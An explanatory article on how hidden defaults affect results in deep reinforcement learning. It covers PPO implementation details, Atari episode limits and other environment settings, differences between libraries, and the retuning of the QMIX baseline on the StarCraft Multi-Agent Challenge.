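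Schulman and colleagues had run a similar test in 2017 and got the opposite result. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, PPO with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82 over seven robot tasks, and the version without clipping or a penalty averaged −0.39. But they tuned only the clipping and penalty settings and left the other hyperparameters, including the learning rate, fixed. Engstrom and colleagues tuned the unclipped version separately and chose policy learning rates 5 to 7.5 times lower than PPO's. Like clipping, a low learning rate keeps updates small, so the unclipped version probably did badly in 2017 because it used a learning rate suited to the clipped algorithm.

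The formula gives a reason to doubt that clipping enforces a trust region. At the start of each update every ratio equals 1, so the first step is the same with or without clipping, and its size depends on the optimiser and the learning rate. If that step carries a ratio beyond 1.2 for a good action, the objective becomes flat and provides no gradient to bring the ratio back. Engstrom and colleagues found on Humanoid that the largest ratios repeatedly exceeded the limit, with and without the optimisations. The average KL divergence stayed small in both versions, but it kept rising in PPO-M, while in full PPO it peaked halfway through training and then fell. A learning rate that shrinks to zero is a plausible cause of the fall.

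### A quarter of a million agents

Engstrom and colleagues tested one package of settings on three tasks. Andrychowicz and colleagues, at Google, implemented more than 50 such choices as options in one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Humanoid and the four-legged Ant). They sorted the choices into eight groups, such as network design or normalisation, because choices within a group are likely to interact. In each experiment they drew the settings of one group at random and kept the rest at a competitive configuration close to the `ppo2` defaults. For each option they reported the 95th percentile of the scores, which is roughly the best score a researcher could expect from trying 20 configurations.

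These robots accept actions between −1 and 1, and an untrained policy draws its actions from a normal distribution whose centre depends on the network's random starting weights. The most surprising finding by Andrychowicz and colleagues was that training goes much better if this distribution starts centred on zero whatever the robot observes, with a fairly small spread. Making the weights of the policy's last layer 100 times smaller is enough to centre it, and this alone raised performance on Humanoid by 66%. They note that publications rarely mention this setting.

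A starting standard deviation of 0.5 for the action distribution worked best on every task except Hopper. With a normal distribution centred on zero, a standard deviation of 1 puts about 32% of actions outside the allowed range, compared with about 5% for 0.5. The program clips these actions to the limit, so an agent that starts with the wider spread spends much of its early experience pushing its joints as hard as it can.

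The finding also clears up what Engstrom and colleagues had measured. Their "orthogonal initialisation" combined the pattern of the starting weights with a separate scale for each layer. Andrychowicz and colleagues varied these separately and found that the pattern hardly matters, apart from two poor options, while the scale of the last policy layer matters a great deal. The studies differ on several other settings too:

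| Setting | Engstrom and colleagues | Andrychowicz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Observation normalisation | No separate test | Crucial on every task except Hopper |
| Value-function clipping | Not among the settings needed for top scores | Lowers scores at every threshold |
| Learning-rate annealing | Needed for top scores | Small gains, except 15% on Ant |
| Gradient clipping | No separate test | Small gain; the threshold hardly matters |
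| Rescaling rewards or values | Reward scaling needed for top scores | Value normalisation vital on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, harmful on Walker2d |

Value clipping shows that a default setting can hurt performance. OpenAI's code included it, and libraries that imitated that code had reason to copy it, but it made agents worse in the largest test anyone had run. Interactions between settings probably explain some of the disagreement between studies. Andrychowicz and colleagues switched value clipping off while testing value normalisation, and they suggest that this may explain why their result on Walker2d differs from the earlier one.

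Their study also compared PPO's objective with several alternatives inside the same program, so that every method had the same supporting settings. PPO was best on four of the five tasks and among the best on HalfCheetah, and the plain policy gradient did worse on all five. The comparison didn't include TRPO, so it doesn't show which of the two is better, but it does show that limiting the size of updates helps even when the hidden settings are equal.

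### What later work has changed

Researchers have confirmed the general result more firmly than any particular list of important settings. Rao and colleagues tested PPO on six tasks from DeepMind's Control Suite, a different set of simulated robots. On some tasks it learned nothing without both learning-rate annealing and advantage normalisation, which rescales the advantages to mean 0 and variance 1. Andrychowicz and colleagues had found that a version of advantage normalisation made little difference on their tasks. The two groups used different tasks and base configurations, so both could be right.

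Rao and colleagues also found that normalising observations greatly improved TRPO but lowered the scores of TD3, an algorithm that learns from stored past experience. Using the same default for every method in a comparison can therefore be unfair.

Studies also disagree about activation functions, which set how each unit of a network responds to its input. Henderson and colleagues usually got the best scores from ReLU or a close variant, while Andrychowicz and colleagues found ReLU the worst option and tanh the best. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated robots, and a post on the ICLR Blog Track warns that the conclusions may not apply to Atari games. Language models have a similar problem. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Liu and Von Werra, 2024) describes important and often overlooked details in OpenAI's early code for training language models on human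 preferences.

In the most direct recent check, a master's thesis titled *How Stable are Baselines*, Janssens (2025) ran PPO, TD3 and SAC from three current libraries: Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL and TorchRL. All three libraries were given the same hyperparameters and tested on eight robot tasks, with five seeds and three million steps per run. The implementations could largely match the results in the original papers, but they sometimes differed significantly from each other. The same year, Hundal and colleagues similarly found that five PPO implementations were not interchangeable on Atari.

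Janssens's "identical settings" covered only the values that every library let users change, and left each library's built-in choice in place for the rest. This is a reasonable rule, and it reproduces what happens when a careful researcher matches every documented setting but still inherits the undocumented ones. Five seeds is a small number, as Janssens acknowledges, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

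The ranking of the algorithms was more stable than their scores. PPO, TD3 and SAC ranked mostly the same across libraries when Janssens gave every library the same hyperparameters, but not when each library used its own defaults.

Unreported settings create a problem for new methods. *Trust Regions Sell, But Who's Buying?* (2026), for example, proposes replacing the usual trust region with one built on "overlap geometry".

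## Episode limits and other settings inherited from the environment

Two teams can run identical PPO code with identical hyperparameters and still report different scores, because the environment library has its own defaults. The best-measured examples come from the Arcade Learning Environment, which lets agents play more than 60 Atari 2600 games. It passes the agent's actions to an emulator and returns the screen and the reward. Researchers usually load the games through another library, such as Gymnasium or Dopamine (a Google framework for reinforcement-learning research), which adds more options.

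### What an Atari library decides

The defaults below come from Castro and from the official documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Environments*.

| Setting | What it does | Usual default |
|---|---|---|
| Episode limit | Stops the game after a fixed amount of play | 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes |
| Frame skip | Repeats each chosen action for several frames | 4 frames |
| Sticky actions | Sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one | 25% of the time in version 5 environments, never in version 4 |
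| Action set | Offers all 18 joystick actions or only those that do something in the game | The reduced set |
| Reward clipping | Cuts every reward to between −1 and 1 | On, following DQN |
| Life loss | Ends the training episode when the player loses one life | Off in Dopamine and Gymnasium, on in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 |

Atari games are deterministic, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of button presses and ignoring the screen. Sticky actions break the memorised sequence by randomly repeating the agent's previous action. The Arcade Learning Environment has switched them on by default since version 0.5.0, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, but Gymnasium's version 4 environments switch them off. According to the documentation, a 25% repeat probability can lower an agent's performance, so readers of a paper need to know this setting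 as well as the game.

Even an environment's full name may not be enough to identify its default settings. An older documentation page for OpenAI Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, lists version 5 of the Atari games with a frame skip of 5 and all 18 actions. The current page lists a frame skip of 4 and a reduced action set. Either the defaults changed under the same name or one of the pages was wrong. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gymnasium* that, by convention, any change in an environment's behaviour should raise its version number.

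Frame skip also changes the effect of other settings. At a discount factor of 0.99, the first 69 steps carry half of the weight on future rewards. Those steps last 4.6 seconds when each covers four frames, and just over one second when each covers one. An episode limit counted in steps also allows more game time at a higher frame skip. EnvPool, a library that runs many environments at once, has a default limit of 27,000 steps, which its documentation lists as 108,000 frames. At a frame skip of 5, the same limit would allow 135,000 frames. Castro trained DQN on five games with different frame skips, using five seeds each, and the setting had a big effect on scores.

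Reward clipping changes which behaviour earns the most reward. In Bowling, ten strikes in a row earn one reward of 300, which clipping reduces to 1. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, found that agents learn to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one by one. They also report that the reduced action set for some games changed between versions of the standard Atari library, which made a Breakout result hard to reproduce.

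The life-loss rule makes losing a life look like the end of the game. That can teach an agent to stay alive, but it also hides from the agent what happens next. In Breakout, for example, the player must press the fire button after every lost life. The screen stays frozen until then, so an agent that hasn't learned to press the button waits until the episode limit.

### Why the episode limit enters learning

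In Gymnasium, termination means that the task itself has ended, for instance because the robot has fallen over, and truncation means that the episode limit has cut the task short. Towers and colleagues note that the older Gym did not clearly separate the two.

The difference matters because most algorithms learn from their own predictions. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step and could continue forever. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the value V of its situation is the next reward plus the discounted value of everything after it:

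V = 1 + γV, so V = 1 / (1 − γ) = 100

During training, the value function moves towards a target y, which combines the reward just received with its own estimate for the next situation s′:

- if the episode continues: y = 1 + 0.99 × V(s′) = 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100
- if the episode has truly ended: y = 1, because no rewards follow

If an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step, with a discount factor of 0.99, and could continue indefinitely, its expected future return is the same when the episode limit stops the run as it was a step earlier. The value target for the last step should therefore be 100. Code that treats the cut-off as a true ending uses a target of 1 instead.

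The wrong target spreads, because the agent normally can't see the clock. If every step looks the same and episodes last T steps, one target in T leaves out the future, and the estimate settles where

V = 1 + γ(1 − 1/T)V

| Episode limit T | Estimated value (correct value: 100) |
|---|---|
| 50 steps | 34 |
| 200 steps | 67 |
| 1,000 steps, the default for most of Gym's robot tasks | 91 |
| 27,000 steps, the usual Atari limit | 99.6 |

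The error is large when the limit is short compared with the horizon that the discount factor sets, and negligible for Atari at γ = 0.99. In real tasks it is also uneven, because a robot that falls early never reaches the limit. The wrong targets therefore affect the agents that do well and the situations they reach.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues tested a correction to PPO in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), using ten seeds per task. When time ran out, their version still added the estimated future value, a technique known as bootstrapping. They trained agents on 300-step episodes of Hopper and Walker2d, then tested them for up to a million steps. The corrected agents clearly outperformed standard PPO, including a version trained with the default limit of 1,000 steps. On Hopper, even 200-step training episodes produced an agent that could hop for at least a million steps,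 about two hours. *Learning to Locomote* (2020), a study of simulated walking robots, found that the same correction helped most on Ant and HalfCheetah, where agents reach the limit more readily. It describes the choice as "often overlooked or left undocumented".

Bootstrapping at the time limit is wrong if the limit is part of the task. In that case, Pardo and colleagues recommend giving the agent the remaining time as an input. When they did this on Hopper with a 300-step limit, the robot learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which gained distance but would have failed had the episode continued. Researchers have to decide whether the time limit is part of the task, but that choice is already made if they use a default limit with an algorithm that ignores the distinction.

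Newer libraries make it easier to handle episode limits correctly. *Jaxnasium* (2026) describes a library that reports termination and truncation separately and saves the last observation of each episode. The observation has to be saved because environments reset automatically and return the first observation of the next episode instead. The training code still has to use this information.

### Five PPO implementations on 56 games

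Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, investigated whether researchers can swap one library's version of an algorithm for another's. They first checked whether researchers do this by searching more than 5,000 papers accepted at NeurIPS and ICML in 2023 for those with "Reinforcement Learning" in the title and references to at least two popular libraries. They found 16 papers that treated implementations as interchangeable, and seven more from other sources.

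Some of these 23 papers replaced an algorithm's original code with another version, and others used two versions of one algorithm in the same study. One used different implementations of SAC for its single-agent and multi-agent experiments. The results differed only marginally, so a change of implementation could have reversed the difference. Papers at good conferences mix implementations in these ways, but the review can't establish how common this is because its search selected papers that already cited several libraries.

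In a pilot study, Hundal and colleagues trained five implementations of DQN on three games with the same hyperparameters. Most did worse than Dopamine's version, which DQN's original developers had recommended as an accurate substitute for their own. The implementations differed in ways that a list of hyperparameters would not normally cover. For example, DQN explores by taking random actions, less and less often as training goes on. Stable-Baselines3 starts reducing the random actions immediately, while Dopamine waits until much later.

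The main study compared PPO from OpenAI Baselines, Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL, RLlib and Tianshou. Hundal and colleagues set the hyperparameters to match across all five and trained five agents per implementation on each of 56 Atari games. The whole project took about 10,000 hours of GPU time. They scored each agent on a scale where random play is 0 and a professional human tester is 1:

score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

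Agents from Baselines, Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL beat the tester in half of their trials. Those from RLlib and Tianshou did so in less than 15%, which is a large gap for what is supposed to be one algorithm. Calling agents that beat the tester "superhuman" is generous, since Toromanoff and colleagues calculated that the median world record is about 44 times the tester's score on the same scale.

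Hundal and colleagues suspected critical bugs in the two weaker implementations and reported the problem to the developers. Tianshou's developers traced it to a misleading code example in their repository. The researchers had followed each library's examples closely and changed only what they had to, as most users would. RLlib's developers had not responded about PPO when the study appeared, so the cause there remains unknown.

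The three better implementations looked equivalent when averaged over all the games, but their scores differed significantly in nine of the 56. At a 5% threshold, about three games would show a significant difference by chance alone, and the weaker results, such as Robotank (p = 0.02), could be among them. Chance can't explain the differences in Atlantis, Double Dunk or Chopper Command, where the p-values were below one in a hundred million.

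### One default behind three differences

Hundal and colleagues then read the source code and found that Baselines loaded its games through Gym, which by default allowed more than 108,000 frames per episode. Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL used Gymnasium, which stopped episodes at 108,000. Hundal and colleagues explicitly set the 108,000-frame limit in Baselines and ran Baselines again. The table gives the average scores for six of the nine games.

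| Game | Stable-Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines, Gym's default limit | Baselines, limit of 108,000 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 848,218 |
| Double Dunk | −2.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −3.0 |
| Tennis | −4.2 | −4.2 | −14.2 | −3.9 |
| Chopper Command | 5,519 | 6,057 | 841 | 914 |
| Gopher | 1,521 | 4,946 | 4,752 | 5,086 |
| Zaxxon | 10,241 | 5,548 | 6,025 | 6,686 |

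Changing the episode limit removed the significant differences in Atlantis, Double Dunk and Tennis. Hundal and colleagues point out that a longer limit affects training, because agents spend more time in a game before it resets. In Atlantis, most of the effect probably comes from agents having more time to score. Toromanoff and colleagues note that agents never die in this game, so the score rises roughly in proportion to the time allowed. In Double Dunk and Tennis, where the agents were losing, the extra time probably let them lose by more.

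Results on the other six games still differed between the libraries. Hundal and colleagues tested two more inconsistencies, in how the libraries clip gradients and in whether they average gradients over several processes. Neither explained the gaps. The developers of Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL later suggested two other possible causes, the handling of time-outs and value-function clipping, but Hundal and colleagues did not test them. A single cause is also unlikely to explain all six gaps, because Baselines differs from the other libraries on Chopper Command, while Stable-Baselines3 is the one that differs on Gopher and Zaxxon.

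### Atlantis in the published record

The same default probably explains the Atlantis score of 2,311,815 in the original PPO paper, whose table of Atari settings lists ten hyperparameters but no episode limit. Toromanoff and colleagues correctly noted that no agent could reach this score in 30 minutes, and called it "almost certainly wrong". But Baselines, OpenAI's own code, averaged 2,088,141 when Hundal and colleagues ran it with Gym's longer limit, so the published score looks like a genuine result from longer games. It still isn't comparable with 30-minute scores from other papers.

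*A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which introduced the C51 algorithm, also had to correct its headline result. An erratum lowered C51's average score over 57 games from 1,010% of the human level to 701%, because the Atlantis test games had run past the 30-minute limit. With the limit in place, the Atlantis score fell from 3.7 million to 841,075, or from 22,824% of the human level to 5,199%, which accounts for the whole 309-point drop in the average. The median stayed at 178%, and C51 still beat its baselines.

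Episode limits also affect comparisons of algorithms across papers. Most Atari papers of the period allowed 30 minutes per episode, but the influential evaluation guidelines by Machado and colleagues (2018) used five. Toromanoff and colleagues tested two agents under each limit: Rainbow, which combines six improvements to DQN, and Rainbow-IQN, their extension of it. They reported scores as a percentage of the human world record.

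| Median score | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 2.35% | 2.61% | 2.83% |
| Rainbow-IQN | 2.61% | 2.81% | 3.13% |

Rainbow-IQN scores higher than Rainbow in every column. But a reader who compared Rainbow-IQN's five-minute score from one paper with Rainbow's 30-minute score from another would conclude that the two algorithms performed equally well.

Toromanoff and colleagues recommend removing the episode limit and stopping a game only after five minutes without any reward. This cutoff is needed because an emulator bug can freeze certain games. When this happened in Battle Zone, they found that 20 hours of random actions neither earned a reward nor ended the game.

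### A replication that changed two of three conclusions

Hundal and colleagues also tested whether changing the implementation could overturn a published finding. They chose a 2017 study by Islam and colleagues, cited more than 300 times, that recommended hyperparameter values for DDPG, an algorithm for controlling robots. Islam and colleagues had used an alternative to the original DDPG code. Hundal and colleagues repeated three of the experiments on HalfCheetah with the Stable-Baselines3 implementation, training five agents for each value and otherwise following the published settings.

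| Hyperparameter | Original finding | With Stable-Baselines3 |
|---|---|---|
| Network size | Layers of 400 and 300 units are best | No better than two layers of 100 |
| Reward scale | Leaving rewards unscaled is best | No clear winner among three scales |
| Batch size | 128 is best | 128 is best |

Hundal and colleagues describe two of the three outcomes as flipped, but in both cases a clear winner became a tie, and none of the recommended values turned out to be the worst. With five agents per value on one task, the experiment could also have missed a real but modest advantage. The result is still a problem for anyone who relied on the 2017 study's recommendations, which held only partly in another library even though the study reported its hyperparameters and code carefully. The experiment does not identify which line of code was responsible.

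### One set of defaults for every agent

In *Dopamine*, Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) tried to solve the problem by choosing a single set of defaults and publishing it. They compared DQN with three successors: C51, a simplified Rainbow, and IQN, which refines C51. The papers that introduced these agents had used different settings. For example, DQN took random actions 10% of the time during training, while the other three settled at 1%, and the length of the warm-up before learning also varied.

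Dopamine's defaults gave all four agents the same values, with 1% random actions. They also turned on sticky actions and ended episodes only at game over, whereas the original papers used no sticky actions and ended episodes at each lost life. One configuration file held all of an experiment's settings, and Dopamine included files for both the published and the default settings.

Castro and colleagues ran all four agents under both the published settings and the uniform defaults, averaging five runs each. On Space Invaders, the agents' relative performance was similar under both. On Seaquest, C51 was far ahead of the others with the published settings and Rainbow beat IQN by a smaller margin, but with the uniform defaults IQN led from early in training.

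Several settings changed at once, so the experiment doesn't show which of them reordered the agents. Separate tests in the same paper offer some hints. Sticky actions usually lowered scores but left Rainbow ahead of DQN. Ending episodes at each lost life sometimes changed scores greatly, though it mattered less for DQN than for the newer agents. However, Castro later found that the life-loss rule had a large effect on DQN, so its influence probably depends on the game as well as the agent.

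Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow across the whole benchmark with sticky actions, all 18 actions and no life-loss signal. The median score fell from 4.20% of the world record in the published results to 2.61%. This drop of 1.59 percentage points is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap they found between DQN and Rainbow under the same settings. Most of their runs used a single seed and their own reimplementation of Rainbow, so part of the drop may come from the code. Still, a researcher who compared a new agent trained under the stricter rules with Rainbow's published scores would have put the new agent at a serious disadvantage.

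Castro and colleagues said that their uniform defaults were a consistent starting point, not the best hyperparameters. They followed most of the guidelines by Machado and colleagues, which call for all 18 actions, but inherited the reduced action set from Gym and documented this in their paper.

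## Inherited baseline settings in cooperative multi-agent research

Cooperative multi-agent research relies heavily on one benchmark, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), and one baseline, the algorithm QMIX. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 75 papers accepted between 2016 and 2022 and found SMAC in 37 of them and QMIX in 35. If QMIX's default settings lowered its performance, dozens of papers may have compared their new methods with a weakened baseline.

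### Small battles in StarCraft

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) uses only the combat from StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game in which players build armies and fight. A separate agent controls each unit on the learning team, and the game's scripted AI controls the enemy. Each agent can see to a distance of nine and attack to a distance of six. The team earns reward for the damage it deals, plus 10 points for each kill and 200 for winning.

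The benchmark has 14 maps, and most of their names list the two armies. On `3s5z_vs_3s6z`, three Stalkers and five Zealots face three Stalkers and six Zealots. On `6h_vs_8z`, six Hydralisks face eight Zealots. On `corridor`, six Zealots face 24 Zerglings, and the agents need to block a narrow passage so the enemy can't surround them.

Samvelyan and colleagues measure the test win rate by pausing training every 10,000 steps and having the agents play 32 battles without random exploration. A battle that reaches the episode limit counts as a defeat. They run each experiment five times and report the median.

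"The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge" sorted its maps into easy, hard and super hard according to how well the algorithms had done on them. Among the super hard maps, QMIX won 69% of its battles on `MMM2` and 49% on `27m_vs_30m`, but no more than 3% on `corridor`, `3s5z_vs_3s6z` and `6h_vs_8z`. Later papers treated these labels as properties of the maps alone, but they also depend on the settings used to train the algorithms in 2019.

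### How QMIX values a team's actions

QMIX's mixing network, g, combines the agents' separate values into one for the team. If Qᵢ(τᵢ, uᵢ) is agent i's value for taking action uᵢ after the history τᵢ of what it has seen and done, the team's value is

Q_tot = g(s, Q₁(τ₁, u₁), …, Q_N(τ_N, u_N)), with ∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

Here s is the full state of the battle, which only the training code can access. The condition on the right, the monotonicity constraint, means that raising one agent's value can never lower the team's value. The program enforces it by taking the absolute value of the mixing weights.

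With this constraint, each agent can pick its own highest-valued action, and together these choices maximise Q_tot. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, but the agents only need to compare 50 individual values.

The monotonicity constraint also limits what QMIX can represent. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Harding and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two agents and three actions each. The team earns 12 if both agents choose the first action, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. Whether the first action is good depends on the partner, but a monotonic network has to rank an agent's actions in the same order whatever the partner does. QMIX learned a value of −12 for the best joint action, and its agents chose actions that earned 0.

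Several later methods relaxed the constraint for this reason. QPLEX applies it to advantages instead of values. WQMIX gives more weight to outcomes that were better than predicted and learns from a second network without the constraint. LICA removes the constraint. Qatten keeps it but uses an attention mechanism to weigh the agents. VDN, an older method, is stricter than QMIX because it adds the agents' values.

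The papers on these newer methods reported that the methods beat QMIX on SMAC, but the results conflict. According to Hu and colleagues, QPLEX and DOP, another relative of QMIX, each beat QMIX in the paper that introduced it, but both lost to QMIX in a third paper.

### The settings behind the comparisons

Samvelyan and colleagues released their training code, PyMARL, with the benchmark and listed QMIX's settings in an appendix. Each agent had a recurrent layer of 64 units. After every episode, the program trained on 32 episodes drawn from the latest 5,000, using the RMSProp optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0005. The probability of a random action, ε, fell from 1 to 0.05 over the first 50,000 steps and then stayed there.

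In 2019, "QMIX on SMAC" could already refer to more than one program. An earlier beta release trained once every eight episodes instead of after each one, and the original QMIX paper used a simpler network to generate the mixing weights. The appendix documents the 2019 values, but they can become hidden defaults when a later paper runs QMIX with them and reports only the algorithm's name.

Hu and colleagues compared the settings of QMIX and its variants and found large differences. In the table below, each arrow points from the earlier setting to the one they used to compare the methods fairly. Network sizes are in thousands and refer to the mixing network, except for LICA and DOP, where they refer to the critic, which evaluates the agents' actions.

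| Method | Optimiser | Batch, in episodes | λ | Network size | Games in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | RMSProp → Adam | 128 | 0 → 0.6 | 41 | 8 |
| Qatten | RMSProp → Adam | 32 → 128 | 0 → 0.6 | 58 | 1 → 8 |
| QPLEX | RMSProp → Adam | 32 → 128 | 0 → 0.6 | 476 → 152 | 1 → 8 |
| LICA | Adam | 32 | 0.8 → 0.6 | 29,696 → 389 | 32 → 8 |
| DOP | RMSProp | 32 and 16 → 64 and 32 | 0.8 | 122 | 4 → 8 |

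DOP has two batch sizes because it learns from both stored and fresh episodes. For QMIX and the variants most like it, Hu and colleagues also lengthened the exploration period from 50,000 steps to 100,000, or 500,000 on `6h_vs_8z`. Their paper is unusually careful, but it is inconsistent about DOP's optimizer. According to the text, every method except VMIX used Adam, while the table lists RMSProp for DOP.

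The parameter λ (lambda) controls how much the training target depends on observed rewards rather than the network's own estimates. The target is a weighted average of returns over one step, two steps, three steps and so on, in which the n-step return has weight (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹. With λ = 0, only the one-step return counts. With λ = 0.6, the first three weights are 0.4, 0.24 and 0.144. Longer returns depend less on an untrained network's poor estimates, but they vary more from one episode to the next. Researchers call this technique eligibility traces.

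For a fixed number of steps, running more games in parallel means fewer policy updates. Hu and colleagues write the total number of sampled steps as S = E · P · I, where E is the length of an episode, P the number of parallel games and I the number of rounds of training. For example, 10 million steps in 100-step episodes allow 100,000 rounds with one game at a time, but only 12,500 with eight. Two papers can therefore report the same number of steps for experiments that differ eightfold in the number of policy updates.

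### Changing one setting at a time

Hu and colleagues changed QMIX's settings one at a time, collecting data from several games in parallel in every run. Switching from RMSProp to Adam, which adds a running average of past gradients, raised the win rate on `corridor` by 100 percentage points. They think Adam makes better use of the large amount of fresh data that parallel games produce.

Exploration mattered most on the maps that QMIX had seemed unable to solve. Lengthening the exploration period from 100,000 to 500,000 steps raised the win rate by 38 points on `6h_vs_8z` and 23 points on `3s5z_vs_3s6z`, but lengthening it to a million steps made learning collapse. Samvelyan and colleagues had guessed that too little exploration was the obstacle on these maps. Once ε reaches 0.05, two particular agents both act at random on only about one step in 400, so they rarely discover a manoeuvre that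 requires both to try something new at once.

Widening the networks from 64 to 256 units added 18 points on `3s5z_vs_3s6z`. A modest λ sped up learning, but λ = 0.9 harmed it. However, the memory size inherited from the 2019 paper, 5,000 episodes, gave more stable learning than 20,000.

### What retuning did for QMIX

The team then tuned all of these settings, except the number of parallel games, separately for each map. They also searched for one general set of values, using only the maps `5m_vs_6m` and `3s5z_vs_3s6z`. The table shows QMIX's median win rates, with the 2019 results for comparison.

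| Map | Samvelyan and colleagues | Hu and colleagues, before tuning | Tuned for each map | General settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `corridor` | 1% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| `3s5z_vs_3s6z` | 2% | 3% | 93% | 75% |
| `6h_vs_8z` | 3% | 0% | 93% | 84% |
| `27m_vs_30m` | 49% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| MMM2 | 69% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| `5m_vs_6m` | 70% | 84% | 90% | 90% |

Tuning QMIX for each map inflates its reported win rates. The published list of candidate values allows 576 combinations before counting network width, and the tuned column gives the best median win rate found, while the untuned QMIX had no such search. Reporting the best score from many configurations on the same test usually overstates the result. But this selection can't plausibly raise a win rate from 0% to 100%, and the general settings produced most of the same improvement.

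The `corridor` result is the most convincing of the three large gains, because the general settings reached 100% there even though the team had tuned them on other maps. The 75% on `3s5z_vs_3s6z` is weaker evidence because that was one of the two tuning maps. The 84% on `6h_vs_8z` depends on a longer exploration period that the team used only on that map, so the settings were not entirely general.

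The median over five runs can hide failed runs. A median of 100% means that at least three of the five runs won every test battle, but the other two could have failed completely. Anyone who needs a method to work on the first attempt would want to see all five results.

### QMIX against its variants

With the settings equalised, Hu and colleagues compared the algorithms on the hard and super hard maps. The published averages below seem to include a map that the comparison doesn't list separately. The last column is newly calculated from the eight listed maps other than `3s5z_vs_3s6z`.

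| Method | Published average | `3s5z_vs_3s6z` | Average of the other eight maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 94.9% | 75% | 96.8% |
| Qatten | 92.7% | 62% | 96.5% |
| QPLEX | 92.5% | 68% | 94.9% |
| VDN | 91.2% | 43% | 96.4% |
| WQMIX | 90.5% | 56% | 94.0% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that QMIX outperforms all of its variants. The evidence is thin, because most of its lead over Qatten and VDN comes from `3s5z_vs_3s6z`, a map used for tuning. On the other eight maps, QMIX leads VDN by 0.4 points, and many scores are already at 100%. One battle out of 32 changes a run's win rate by about three points. The comparison supports a weaker conclusion much better, that the variants' reported advantage over QMIX disappears when all the methods get similar settings.

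LICA averaged only 29.2%, but the equalised settings may have hurt it. Hu and colleagues made its critic about 76 times smaller and gave it 10 million samples, whereas the LICA paper used 64 million. They simply reused QMIX's settings for VDN and WQMIX. Equal settings do not guarantee a fair comparison, as a later section discusses.

The team tested the monotonicity constraint more directly by removing it from VMIX and from their own method, RIIT, while leaving everything else unchanged. Both methods choose actions with a separate policy network, so they can work without the constraint. When the team removed the absolute value from the mixing weights, both methods learned less efficiently on the StarCraft maps tested. The constraint therefore seems to help on SMAC, perhaps because it excludes solutions that the task doesn't need from the search.

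This result may not carry over to other tasks. Hu and colleagues argue that SMAC's reward suits QMIX because damage and kills can be divided fairly among the agents. They prove that a monotonic network can represent any "purely cooperative" task, but their definition excludes cases where one agent's gain is another's loss, such as the two-agent game above. They expect that variants with a looser constraint may do better on such tasks. They also found that QMIX could solve the game after they changed the penalty from −12 to −0.5, so the choice of reward also matters.

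### Which StarCraft

The version of StarCraft II is another inherited setting. Samvelyan and colleagues asked researchers not to change the map files, the difficulty of the scripted AI or the episode limits. Their list doesn't include the game version, and different groups have used different versions.

Hu and colleagues used release 4.10, which is newer than 4.6, and warned that their results are not directly comparable with earlier work on 4.6. The following year, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reported in *Consensus Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that they used 4.6.2 "instead of the simpler SC2.4.10". They gave the full build number but didn't measure how much easier 4.10 is.

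The MMM2 results in the table above show the same pattern. QMIX won 69% of battles in 2019 and 98% in Hu and colleagues' untuned runs on release 4.10. Those runs also used larger batches and eight parallel games, so the increase can't be attributed to the game version alone.

Hu and colleagues ran QMIX on StarCraft II 4.10 both before and after retuning, so the game release doesn't explain the gains. However, their claim that the retuned methods exceed previously published results is weaker, because that comparison mixes releases.

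### QMIX in 75 papers

Gorsane and colleagues collected published QMIX results and found that scores on several maps differed widely between papers, as we would expect if the settings also differed. On MMM2, the game version and the length of training explained some of the variation, but scores still differed between papers that matched on these and every other reported detail. Gorsane and colleagues conclude that unreported implementation details or differences in evaluation are responsible for part of the remaining variation.

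They also looked at four maps, including MMM2, and fixed the training length at 2 million steps. The QMIX scores still varied between papers, and they report that the variation was larger than the game version would explain. They read many of the scores off published graphs, to within 5% of the plotted value, and most StarCraft papers run only about five seeds. Small differences could therefore be noise or measurement error, but neither explains the large ones well.

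Many papers leave out information that would help settle the matter. Of the 75 papers, 87% reported the training time and 71% the number of independent runs, but only 35% reported the number of test episodes and 27% how often they tested. Public code repositories were available for 48%, and only one paper used a statistical test.

Gorsane and colleagues recommend 2 million steps as the standard training length for methods like QMIX that learn from stored experience, partly because StarCraft takes a lot of compute to run. Hu and colleagues used 10 million. An exploration period of 500,000 steps takes up 5% of the longer run and 25% of the shorter one, so the settings that improved QMIX's results over 10 million steps may not be the best ones for 2 million.

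The choice of maps can also change which algorithm performs best. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the raw data from the 2019 SMAC experiments, in which QMIX had clearly outperformed VDN over 14 maps. When they kept only six maps, a typical number for a paper, the two algorithms performed equally well overall and VDN learned faster.

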